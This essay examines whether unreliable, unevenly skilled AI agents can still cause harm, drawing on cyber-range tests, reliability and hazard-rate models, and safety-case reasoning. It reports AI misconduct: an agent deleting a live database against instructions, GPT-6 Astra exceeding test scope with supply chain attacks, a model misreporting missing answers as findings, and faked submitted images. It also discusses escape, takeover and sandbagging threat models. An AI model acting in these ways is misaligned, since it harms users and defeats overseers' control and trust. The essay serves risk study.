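# Can an unreliable AI agent still be dangerous? Uneven abilities and the measurement of risk

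## What is the dispute about?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a program that runs code. A system that searches an airline's site, picks a seat and pays for it is an agent, while a chatbot that only suggests a flight is not. People use agents for programming, research and customer service, but the same agent can do expert work on a hard task and botch another that looks easier. People who study the risks of AI disagree about what this unevenness means for safety. Some think an agent that often fails at ordinary work cannot do much serious harm. Others reply that serious harm takes only a few skills, which an agent may have even if it lacks many others.

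Two tests of one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, show how wide the gap can be. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its staff's working week, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tied for first place. Its output met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if a person had handed it in. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

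Five weeks later the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a very different result. GPT-6 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attacks), in every run it completed. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for a model to find, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

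Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore evidence of what the model can do under favourable conditions, and much weaker evidence of what a stranger could do to a real company with the public version. GPT-6.2 Astra got through the network in well under half the time the earlier model took, yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that it also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

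### The two claims

On the first view, low reliability limits harm because a serious attack is a long project. The attacker has to find a way in, recover from surprises, keep track of what has worked and finish the plan. An agent that loses track of ordinary projects will lose track of criminal ones too, and outside a laboratory its mistakes will alert defenders or close off the way in. There was good evidence of this unreliability at the start of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that agents often lost track of their progress as tasks grew longer, and that a pop-up advertisement could derail an entire task. Zero Energy poses a problem for this view, since a break-in with a median length of 42.6 hours is a long project. But it had no alert defenders, so it doesn't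 test whether an agent's mistakes would give it away.

The second view is that narrow skill is enough. An attacker needs the agent to be good at the attack, so its failures at charts and research plans don't matter. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer, makes this argument in response to a different reassurance, that catastrophe must wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost everything a person can. The essay argues that "narrow expertise in a dangerous domain is enough to cause disaster". A malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs a model that is strong in biology, and its other abilities hardly matter. The same is true of cyberattacks at scale and of helping an amateur build a dirty bomb. Because progress has been uneven so far, the essay argues, the first risks to whole societies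 should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

Transformer argues from examples, which support some of its points better than others. In the biology case, the person is already an expert and already motivated, so much of the planning and persistence comes from a human. The essay's best-known image, a toddler with a gun, also assumes that someone left a loaded gun within reach. The essay grants that some risks, including loss of control, do depend on AGI. It doesn't discuss success rates, and a narrow skill can still fail nine times in ten. Its forecast also doesn't quite fit the agent that broke into Zero Energy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. That is a broad system with odd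 gaps in its abilities, which is harder to reason about than a specialized one.

### What the words mean

An agent's success rate on a task is the share of attempts it completes, and its average reliability is the average of its success rates over a broad mix of ordinary tasks, such as booking flights, tidying spreadsheets, fixing bugs and answering customers. The second view's objection to this average is partly arithmetic. If the average covers a hundred equally weighted tasks and one of them is breaking into a server, an agent that goes from never managing the break-in to always managing it raises its average by only one percentage point, say from 65% to 66%.

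A dangerous capability is a skill that could cause serious harm if somebody used it, such as writing exploits. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in software to make it do what its owner forbids. For example, a shop's website might have a search box that wrongly treats certain text as a command to the site's database. The flaw is the vulnerability, and the text that makes the site hand over its customer list is the exploit. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Zero-days are valuable to attackers because even customers who install every update promptly are still exposed.

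Developers build these ideas into their own rules. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, with no human involved. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI rates both Astra models at this level. Neither condition refers to the model's performance at other work, so the framework supports the second view. But planning and carrying out an attack, as the second condition requires, takes several skills, some of which look much like those used in ordinary project work.

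### Can it, how often, would it?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one, although the answer to one gives little guidance on the others. Capability is whether an agent can do something at all. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes capability tests as tests of what AI systems can and cannot do. Reliability is how often the agent succeeds. Propensity is whether it would do something unasked, given the chance. Suppose a company uses an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent may be able to delete the old database (capability), it may finish the move properly eight times out of ten (reliability), and it may or may not delete the old database after being told not to (propensity).

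A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because performance depends heavily on the test examples and the wording of the instructions. Bengio and colleagues conclude from this that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given dangerous task.

Reliability has a stricter meaning in technical work than in everyday use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines it as consistent performance over time and across repetitions, and the glossary of Bengio and colleagues adds that the system must be performing its intended function. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and the severity of failures. It argues that all four are independent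 of raw capability, so a very capable agent can be unreliable and a weak one can be dependable within its limits.

Their measure of consistency can differ between agents with the same average success rate. For a task on which an agent has success rate *p*, the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest has the same 50% average as one with an even chance at each task, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. If breaking into servers is among the tasks that the first agent always completes, its owner can rely on it for break-ins despite its 50% average.

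Zero Energy provides clear evidence of capability and fairly strong evidence of reliability at that particular job. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 76%. It provides no evidence about propensity, because breaking in was the assignment.

### Where "jagged" comes from

Researchers call a profile of abilities jagged when it is much more uneven across tasks than a typical person's. The word entered this debate through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a randomised experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used OpenAI's GPT-4. The study circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). On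 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. On a task chosen to be outside those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a jagged frontier because it ran between tasks that seemed similarly difficult, even within one workflow.

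That experiment measured people with an AI assistant. Later writers applied the word "jagged" to the AI system itself, and then to agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) applies it to an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending-machine business. Claude could manage logistics, set up ordering and find products, but it still failed because its competence had gaps that were hard to foresee. Bengio and colleagues use "jagged" for general-purpose AI. Their examples include gold-medal results in mathematics competitions alongside trouble counting the objects in a picture, inconsistent answers to similar questions, and systems that do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. They conclude that this variability makes it "difficult to assess general-purpose AI capabilities with a single metric".

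Some of their examples are now out of date. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 study, tried Anthropic's newest model in November 2026 and wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The remaining gaps were in taste and judgment. When he asked the model to rebuild a famously hard literature course, it produced something accurate but joyless, and did not identify the problem until he pointed it out.

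*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats jaggedness mainly as a nuisance for users, because a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use well if nobody can tell in advance where it will fail. A model that is unimpressive on average but excellent at something dangerous matters more for safety, and people have little practice in spotting one. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes the general point that human intuitions about where an AI system will struggle are unreliable, because AI profiles are unlike human ones. A manager who sees a new employee misread the results of a simple experiment may reasonably doubt that the same person could take over a company's network. The first view in the dispute relies on a similar inference, which would have been wrong for GPT-6 Astra. How uneven agents are in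 general has to be measured.

### Three routes to harm

An agent can cause harm by accident, through misuse, or through unsanctioned actions, meaning ones that nobody asked for or allowed. Low reliability affects each of these differently.

In an accident, an agent fails at legitimate work and the failure does damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, and an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In these cases low reliability is the hazard, so it can't count as a protection. Average reliability is also a poor guide to how bad accidents will be, because it gives a formatting slip and a deleted database the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues therefore compute risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the expected severity when it does. They keep the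 resulting safety score out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average score.

Misuse is harm that a person directs an agent to do. That person chooses the task, and will choose one the agent is good at. Reliability still matters, but the relevant measures are the agent's success rate on the attack and the cost of each success. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that the model averaged 100% success on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 52% on evasion, so its abilities are uneven even within hacking. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

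The risk of unsanctioned action depends on an agent's propensity for it as well as on its abilities. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports independent tests in which the model went beyond the scope its testers had set. A supply chain attack tampers with software that other programs depend on, and so reaches everyone who uses those programs. The Replit deletion falls between unsanctioned action and an accident, since the assistant was doing assigned work but did something its instructions ruled out. Bengio and colleagues class both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions. This dispute requires separating the two, because low reliability makes accidents more frequent but might make a long unsanctioned scheme less likely to succeed. The first view is strongest for unsanctioned action, because an agent acting for itself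 has no accomplice to choose its targets or repair its mistakes.

A weakness can also make an agent more dangerous. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra often drifts beyond its assignment, and links this to its trouble understanding what users want. An agent with that weakness scores worse at office work and is also more likely to do something nobody asked for.

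## Why might low reliability limit the harm an agent can do?

The view that unreliable agents can't do much harm combines four arguments. Each depends on a different premise, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

1. Errors compound. Even a small chance of a mistake at each step makes a long attack likely to fail. The premise is that the agent can't repair most of its mistakes.
2. People withhold access from agents they don't trust. The premise is that an agent needs somebody's permission to reach the things it could damage.
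3. People notice bungled attempts. The premise is that the first attempts do little harm, and that whoever sees them understands them and acts.
4. Catastrophe takes many skills at once, so the weakest one decides. The premise is that every route to catastrophe depends on something the agent does badly.

### Errors compound

Suppose an attack has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the attack. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of steps right completes a 50-step attack with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

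Small changes in *p* have a large effect on the chance that the whole attack succeeds. At 99% per step, the same attack succeeds about 61% of the time. An agent that makes errors on 5% of steps can still reach 99% if it notices and repairs four in five of them, because only 1% of steps then end the attack. The argument therefore depends on how well agents recover from errors as well as how often they make them. It also covers only a single attempt, and an attacker may be able to start again.

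Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a similar pattern in tests of real agents by METR, a research organisation. METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Across METR's 170 tasks, a very simple model fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person, however far it has already got.

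Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord gives each agent a half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. If the half-life is *T*, the agent completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*T*), and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent should complete tasks about a third as long as its half-life 80% of the time, and tasks about a seventieth as long 99% of the time. The best model in the data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly fits this pattern, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

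By this formula, an agent with a half-life of one hour has about a 0.4% chance of completing an attack that would take a person eight hours. This limit may be temporary, because METR found that time horizons were doubling every seven months. At that rate, the half-life would double three times in 21 months, reaching eight hours and raising the chance of success to 50%.

Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, *k*, for how the hazard changes during a task, so the formula becomes 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*). The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is lower. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model, with most near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With *k* at 0.6, the agent with a one-hour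 horizon has about a 9% chance of completing the eight-hour attack, more than twenty times the earlier figure. The new formula predicts less success on short tasks than the half-life model did and much more on long ones, which weakens the case that agents can't complete long attacks. Ord warns that predictions for very short and very long tasks remain uncertain, because another curve fits the data slightly better and gives quite different answers there.

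Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same falling hazard can appear when the hazard within each task is constant or rising, as long as some tasks are harder than others. The falling hazard therefore doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. It completes about 45% of one-hour tasks and 12.5% of eight-hour tasks. A constant hazard fitted to the one-hour figure would predict only 0.2% at eight hours. An attacker whose eight-hour job is of the easier type has a 25% chance of success, twice the average.

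There is some evidence that real tasks divide in this way. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when an agent repeated one of METR's tasks, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of an agent's unreliability on that test suite therefore comes from tasks it nearly always fails, and is a poor measure of how reliably it does the tasks it can do.

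Zhao's experiments give the compounding argument some support. On an artificial task with checkable steps, Zhao asked two open AI models for either a certain number of steps or twice as many, and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on these steps when the task was longer. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. If real attacks behave like this, *p* falls as *n* grows, and *p*ⁿ overstates the chance of success.

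### Can an incoherent agent pursue a harmful goal?

An agent that means harm without anyone directing it needs a steady aim as well as a low error rate. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

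error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the fraction of total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for a model that picks the same wrong option every time and 1 for a model whose errors have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025, on tasks that included science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held across attempts at the same question. The longer half of a model's attempts was much more incoherent than the shorter half,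 with similar accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected.

Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall and became more coherent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less coherent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. Averaging several answers did reduce incoherence, and in a test with groups of up to 32 answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't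 return to the same situation and act again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". This supports the view that unreliable agents would make poor schemers. It is weaker evidence that they would be harmless, because a model can be both highly incoherent and highly capable. In the software tests, the researchers scored each attempt by which checks the code passed. For a single check that a model passes with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is *p*. A model that passes nine times in ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, compared with 0 for a model that never passes.

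For misuse, the finding is if anything worrying, because a person supplies the goal and another attempt can fix failures that vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues also qualify the finding for agents that act on their own. They believe training had given the models broadly the right goals for the tasks they tested, and they expect that if developers train a capable model towards the wrong goal, that error will come to dominate as the random errors shrink.

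### Withheld access

A hospital that has watched an agent muddle its appointments is unlikely to let it control drug doses. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra and Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss how much this kind of caution slows AI down. In Cotra's summary of Narayanan's view, agents have to learn from failures in real use, but people may not want to be "guinea pigs". Narayanan adds that where agents work well depends largely on how much damage their errors do. He finds tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because a flawed report does less damage than a wrong purchase.

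That explains why useful agents spread slowly through cautious organisations. It would limit harm only if harmful agents spread in the same way, which Cotra doubts. She is concerned with where the first explosive consequences will appear, and she points out that regulation and people's preferences won't hold back illegitimate uses as they do helpful ones. A criminal can run an agent on his own computer whether or not a hospital would trust it. Organisations also grant access job by job. A software company may reasonably refuse to let an agent negotiate contracts but still give it all of the company's code, because it codes well. And an agent that can break into systems may not need anyone to grant it access.

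### Bungled attempts

Failure could also protect people by warning them. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024), a pseudonymous writer who works as a computational physicist, expects that if many flawed AIs secretly want to overthrow humanity, the most overconfident will attack first, fail, and alert everyone to the danger. The title refers to a video-game player who charged at the enemy before his team was ready.

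In a toy simulation, a thousand hostile AIs each guess how many years they must prepare to have a good chance of victory. The correct figure is ten, and the guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two. Each AI attacks once the time it guessed has passed. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, roughly six years too early. In a second version, developers release AIs one after another over five years, and the later ones plan better and need less time to prepare. Across 10,000 runs of this version, the median first attack came 7.6 years too early.

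titotal offers these numbers only as illustrations, and they depend heavily on how many independent guesses there are. With ten AIs, the first attack moves to about 7.5 years. With three, there is a reasonable chance that it comes on time, since each AI has an even chance of guessing too high and all three will do so one time in eight. A thousand copies of one model would probably share the same misjudgement, so they might behave more like one guess than a thousand. The simulation is more convincing for a world with many different hostile models than for one with many copies of a single model.

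People also have to recognise the warning. titotal acknowledges that a laughably bad attack might lull them into a false sense of security. In the story that accompanies the simulation, people dismiss the first escaped AIs as a new kind of malware, and governments ban almost all AI development only after several disasters, including an outbreak that kills thousands. So this argument is about how people might avoid extinction by learning from smaller disasters. It gives little reason to think that low reliability would prevent harms the size of those disasters.

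Grilo (2024) uses a simple calculation in *titotal on AI risk scepticism* to show how much warnings might help. Grilo starts with one death from AI a year and assumes that society reacts so strongly that each doubling of the death toll is half as likely as the last. About 33 doublings separate one death from eight billion, so the annual risk of extinction would be around one in eight billion. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed strength of the reaction. If each doubling were 80% as likely as the last, the same calculation would give about one in 1,500.

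### The weakest skill

*The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, an earlier post whose argument titotal restates in 2024, starts from the observation that all complex software has bugs and all people have blind spots. Developers find and remove the flaws that hurt a system at its intended job, but have little reason to look for others. If a system designs factories, for example, its developers would have little reason to debug its political judgment. Such a system might be able to escape and attack long before it could win, because conquering the world takes many skills that its developers never tested.

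Human examples make it plausible that an agent could be very good at one thing and bad at another. titotal's *The bullseye framework* uses the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose wild conspiracy theories did no harm to his chess. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* describes a hypothetical computer copy of Bob, a bricklayer who gambles, drinks and believes that the world is flat. A million copies of Bob could transform the building trade, but they would be bad at conquering the world. titotal sees no reason why an AI couldn't be superhuman at mathematics and as bad at geopolitics as a foolish person.

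As with compounding errors, the success rates multiply. If a plan needs five skills, and an agent is 95% reliable at four of them and 10% reliable at the fifth, the plan works about 8% of the time. Even perfecting the four strong skills would raise that only to 10%. But an agent can choose among plans, so weak skills limit the harm it can do only if every good plan needs at least one of them.

Readers of the post objected that an agent that knows it can't do a backflip will avoid plans that need one, or persuade someone to teach it. It could slowly gather money and influence through a computer, and leave the risky parts until it had improved. One reply is that slow plans depend on many unpredictable people, and that no training data exist for running a secret worldwide conspiracy. An agent that waits also risks being discovered or facing a stronger rival. The argument that low reliability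 limits harm therefore still has some force for plans to take over the world, which seem hard to carry out without some untested step.

Another objection, from a commenter on *The bullseye framework*, is that bugs don't last, because people will build a better system if today's fails. titotal replied that early failures change the conditions that later systems face. A flawed AI that killed many people would bring regulation, research and tighter security, and humanity would be safe if its defences improved faster than the attackers did. The speed of debugging therefore matters, and it has varied. Go systems went from beating good players to beating everyone within months because they could practise against themselves, while self-driving cars took far longer because they had to learn from rare events on real roads.

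Commenters also disputed whether the skills needed for a takeover lie outside an AI's training. One noted that companies will want AIs that can plan strategy, influence people, secure networks and run large organisations, all of which would be useful for taking control. Another thought that an agent would have to be close to the best in all of these areas, which almost no person is. The reply was that AI models tend to improve across the board, a pattern also noted in the discussion about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that evidence, a model's weakest skill is likely to improve along with its strongest.

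This debate is about world conquest. Stealing a company's customer records takes far fewer skills, and a human attacker can supply some of them. An agent is less likely to lack a necessary skill when a harm requires fewer of them.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers use a more careful version of the same reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation also use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument as an argument that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

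*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks, which holds that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm. The model must be incapable even with no safeguards in place. This distinguishes inability from control, where safeguards prevent the harm, and from trustworthiness, where the system could do harm but consistently doesn't.

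The template works down from a general claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, to results that a test can check:

- The developer lists the ways in which the model might help an attacker. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person with no hacking expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
- The developer picks test tasks that stand in for the real attack. In the example, these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.
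- Experiments with people, or expert judgment, set the score that would count as real help. Here it is the score at which the model would raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
- Evaluators test the model, with as much effort to draw out its abilities as the attacker in question could make. For a sophisticated attacker, that includes giving the model tools and training it further on relevant examples.

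Even the formal version of the inability argument depends on whether the model stays below the threshold for specific dangerous skills, not on its average reliability.

Goemans and colleagues list ways the case could fail. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly. A hostile state might have better training data than the evaluators and get more out of the model. A model might deliberately underperform, though they thought this very unlikely for 2024 systems. New kinds of attack are also hard to test for in advance, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model quickly.

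Another problem is that an agent with uneven abilities could fail at a route to harm that people find easy and succeed at a harder one. Under the template, developers test at least the easiest routes, on the grounds that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That rule is sensible if the model finds the same things easy as people do.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on inability arguments, openly or implicitly, to show that current systems were safe. OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about hacking for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, since it rates both at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A safety case for these models has to depend on safeguards or on how the models behave.

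Narayanan was sceptical that agents would quickly become more reliable, but he did not think people should count on low reliability to prevent escape. He told Cotra that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. But when she raised escape and self-reproduction as dangerous abilities to watch for, he said that people should assume every model will have them, and that "safety shouldn't rely on that being difficult". He called this partly a conservative assumption, but he also argued that a defence which depends on keeping the world out of a dangerous state can fail all at once. In his view, if weak models spread first, people can build defences and strengthen those defences as models improve, but they will have had no practice if the first model to escape is very strong.

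Cotra questioned whether defenders would keep up, since powerful AIs might work together against human control and leave people without trustworthy AIs to defend them. Narayanan agreed that his position assumes that defence can win and that clear warning signs will come first. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that the balance in cybersecurity was shifting towards attackers as AI became more capable, but at the time he saw no such evidence in any field.

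## How uneven are current agents?

An agent's ordinary failures are a weaker guide to its danger when its best and worst skills are further apart. If it is only slightly better at hacking than at office work, its failures at office work are a fair guide to its hacking ability. The gap is hard to measure because the same score can mean different things on two tests. A score of 60% might be worse than most adults would do on a set of visual puzzles but better than most professionals would do on a set of hacking exercises.

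### Comparing models with people

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way round this problem. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model with people on every task. For each task they take the average human score, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. A model that scores *x* then has a z-score:

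*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

A z-score of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the human average. That would put it ahead of about 98% of people if human scores follow a normal distribution. Together, a model's z-scores form its jaggedness profile. Because individual people are uneven too, the model is compared with a whole group, and it counts as jagged only where its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the group's.

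Models can be so far ahead of people at some tasks that one enormous z-score would swamp the rest. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores: anything above a limit *C* counts as *C*, and anything below −*C* counts as −*C*. They suggest a limit of about 3. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across *N* tasks:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

Here *z*ᵢ is the clipped score on task *i* and *z̄* is the average of those scores. *J* is 0 for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at everything. *J* can't be higher than *C*.

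The paper gives an example with two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, which gives a z-score of −1.02. The two z-scores average 0.49, and each is about 1.50 away from that average, so *J* is 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, has z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its *J* is 0.91.

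Gemini 3 Pro's abilities are more even than the older model's because it caught up on the puzzles. It is also better at mathematics, so *J* can fall while a model's strongest ability improves.

Two tasks are too few to show how jagged either model is. *J* is then half the gap between the two z-scores, and a different pair of tests could give a very different value. The human comparison groups also differ, since the people who take AIME are unusually good at mathematics. The models' mathematics scores would be much higher if they were compared with ordinary adults. Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration and leave the measurement of real models to future research.

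As a measure of danger, *J* has other weaknesses:

- Clipping hides extreme peaks. With *C* at 3, a model three standard deviations above the average human hacker gets the same score as one ten standard deviations above.
- *J* does not identify the peak. A model that is brilliant at hacking and poor at poetry has the same *J* as a model with those abilities reversed.
- Averaging dilutes a single peak. A model that matches the average person at 99 skills and has a z-score of 3 at hacking has a *J* of about 0.3, far lower than either Gemini model in the example.

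The full profile avoids the second and third problems because it keeps every skill separate. Morris and colleagues want to use profiles to tell apart models that are dangerous in different ways. For example, a model that is good at hacking and easy for users to talk out of its safeguards poses a different risk from one that is persuasive but often wrong.

They think unevenness could make a model either more or less dangerous. A very uneven system might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences, but it might also lack the breadth to carry out a complicated plan without human help. They suggest that a more even system could pose a greater risk of escaping human control, so they would track a model's floor, the level it reaches across all skills, as well as its peaks. This is a more careful version of the weakest-skill argument, but whether it is reassuring about hacking depends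 on how high the floor must be for an attack to succeed.

### Ordinary work

No single human baseline covers both ordinary jobs and hacking, so the best available comparison is between the same model's results on each.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The top rate has risen quickly from 2.5% in October 2025, when the index first appeared, but the best agent's work was still worse than the professional's on more than four in five projects.

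*AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes an index of 240 projects that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. Agents had 24 hours per project, and a second AI played a demanding client and sent faulty work back. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and the other models had $50, partly because Fable 5 costs more to run. Its lead is therefore not purely a difference in skill.

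In this mix of projects, the time a person needed was a poor predictor of how hard the agents found the work, although it is a good predictor for programming. This limits what we can learn from METR's time horizons about other kinds of work. The centre also tried replacing human judges with AI judges, which overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model itself.

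Newer models do better on office tasks but still fall short. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the criteria. Hong and colleagues found that models were better at clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that require judgment. When they gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style and asked for a graphic, it made a chart with too much information to read easily. They had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, and leaving out such tasks makes the average score lower than it would be for the whole job.

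A score based on single tries can also make a model look more dependable than it is. For example, a model with a 97% chance of answering an easy question correctly has only about an 86% chance of getting it right five times in a row, if its mistakes are independent.

Vision is another weak spot. According to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, perception in visually complex settings remains fragile even in systems that otherwise seem highly capable. This weakness would hurt an agent on many of the Remote Labor Index's design projects and on Epoch's graphics. It should matter much less in an attack on a computer network, which mostly involves reading text and typing commands.

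### Breaking into computers

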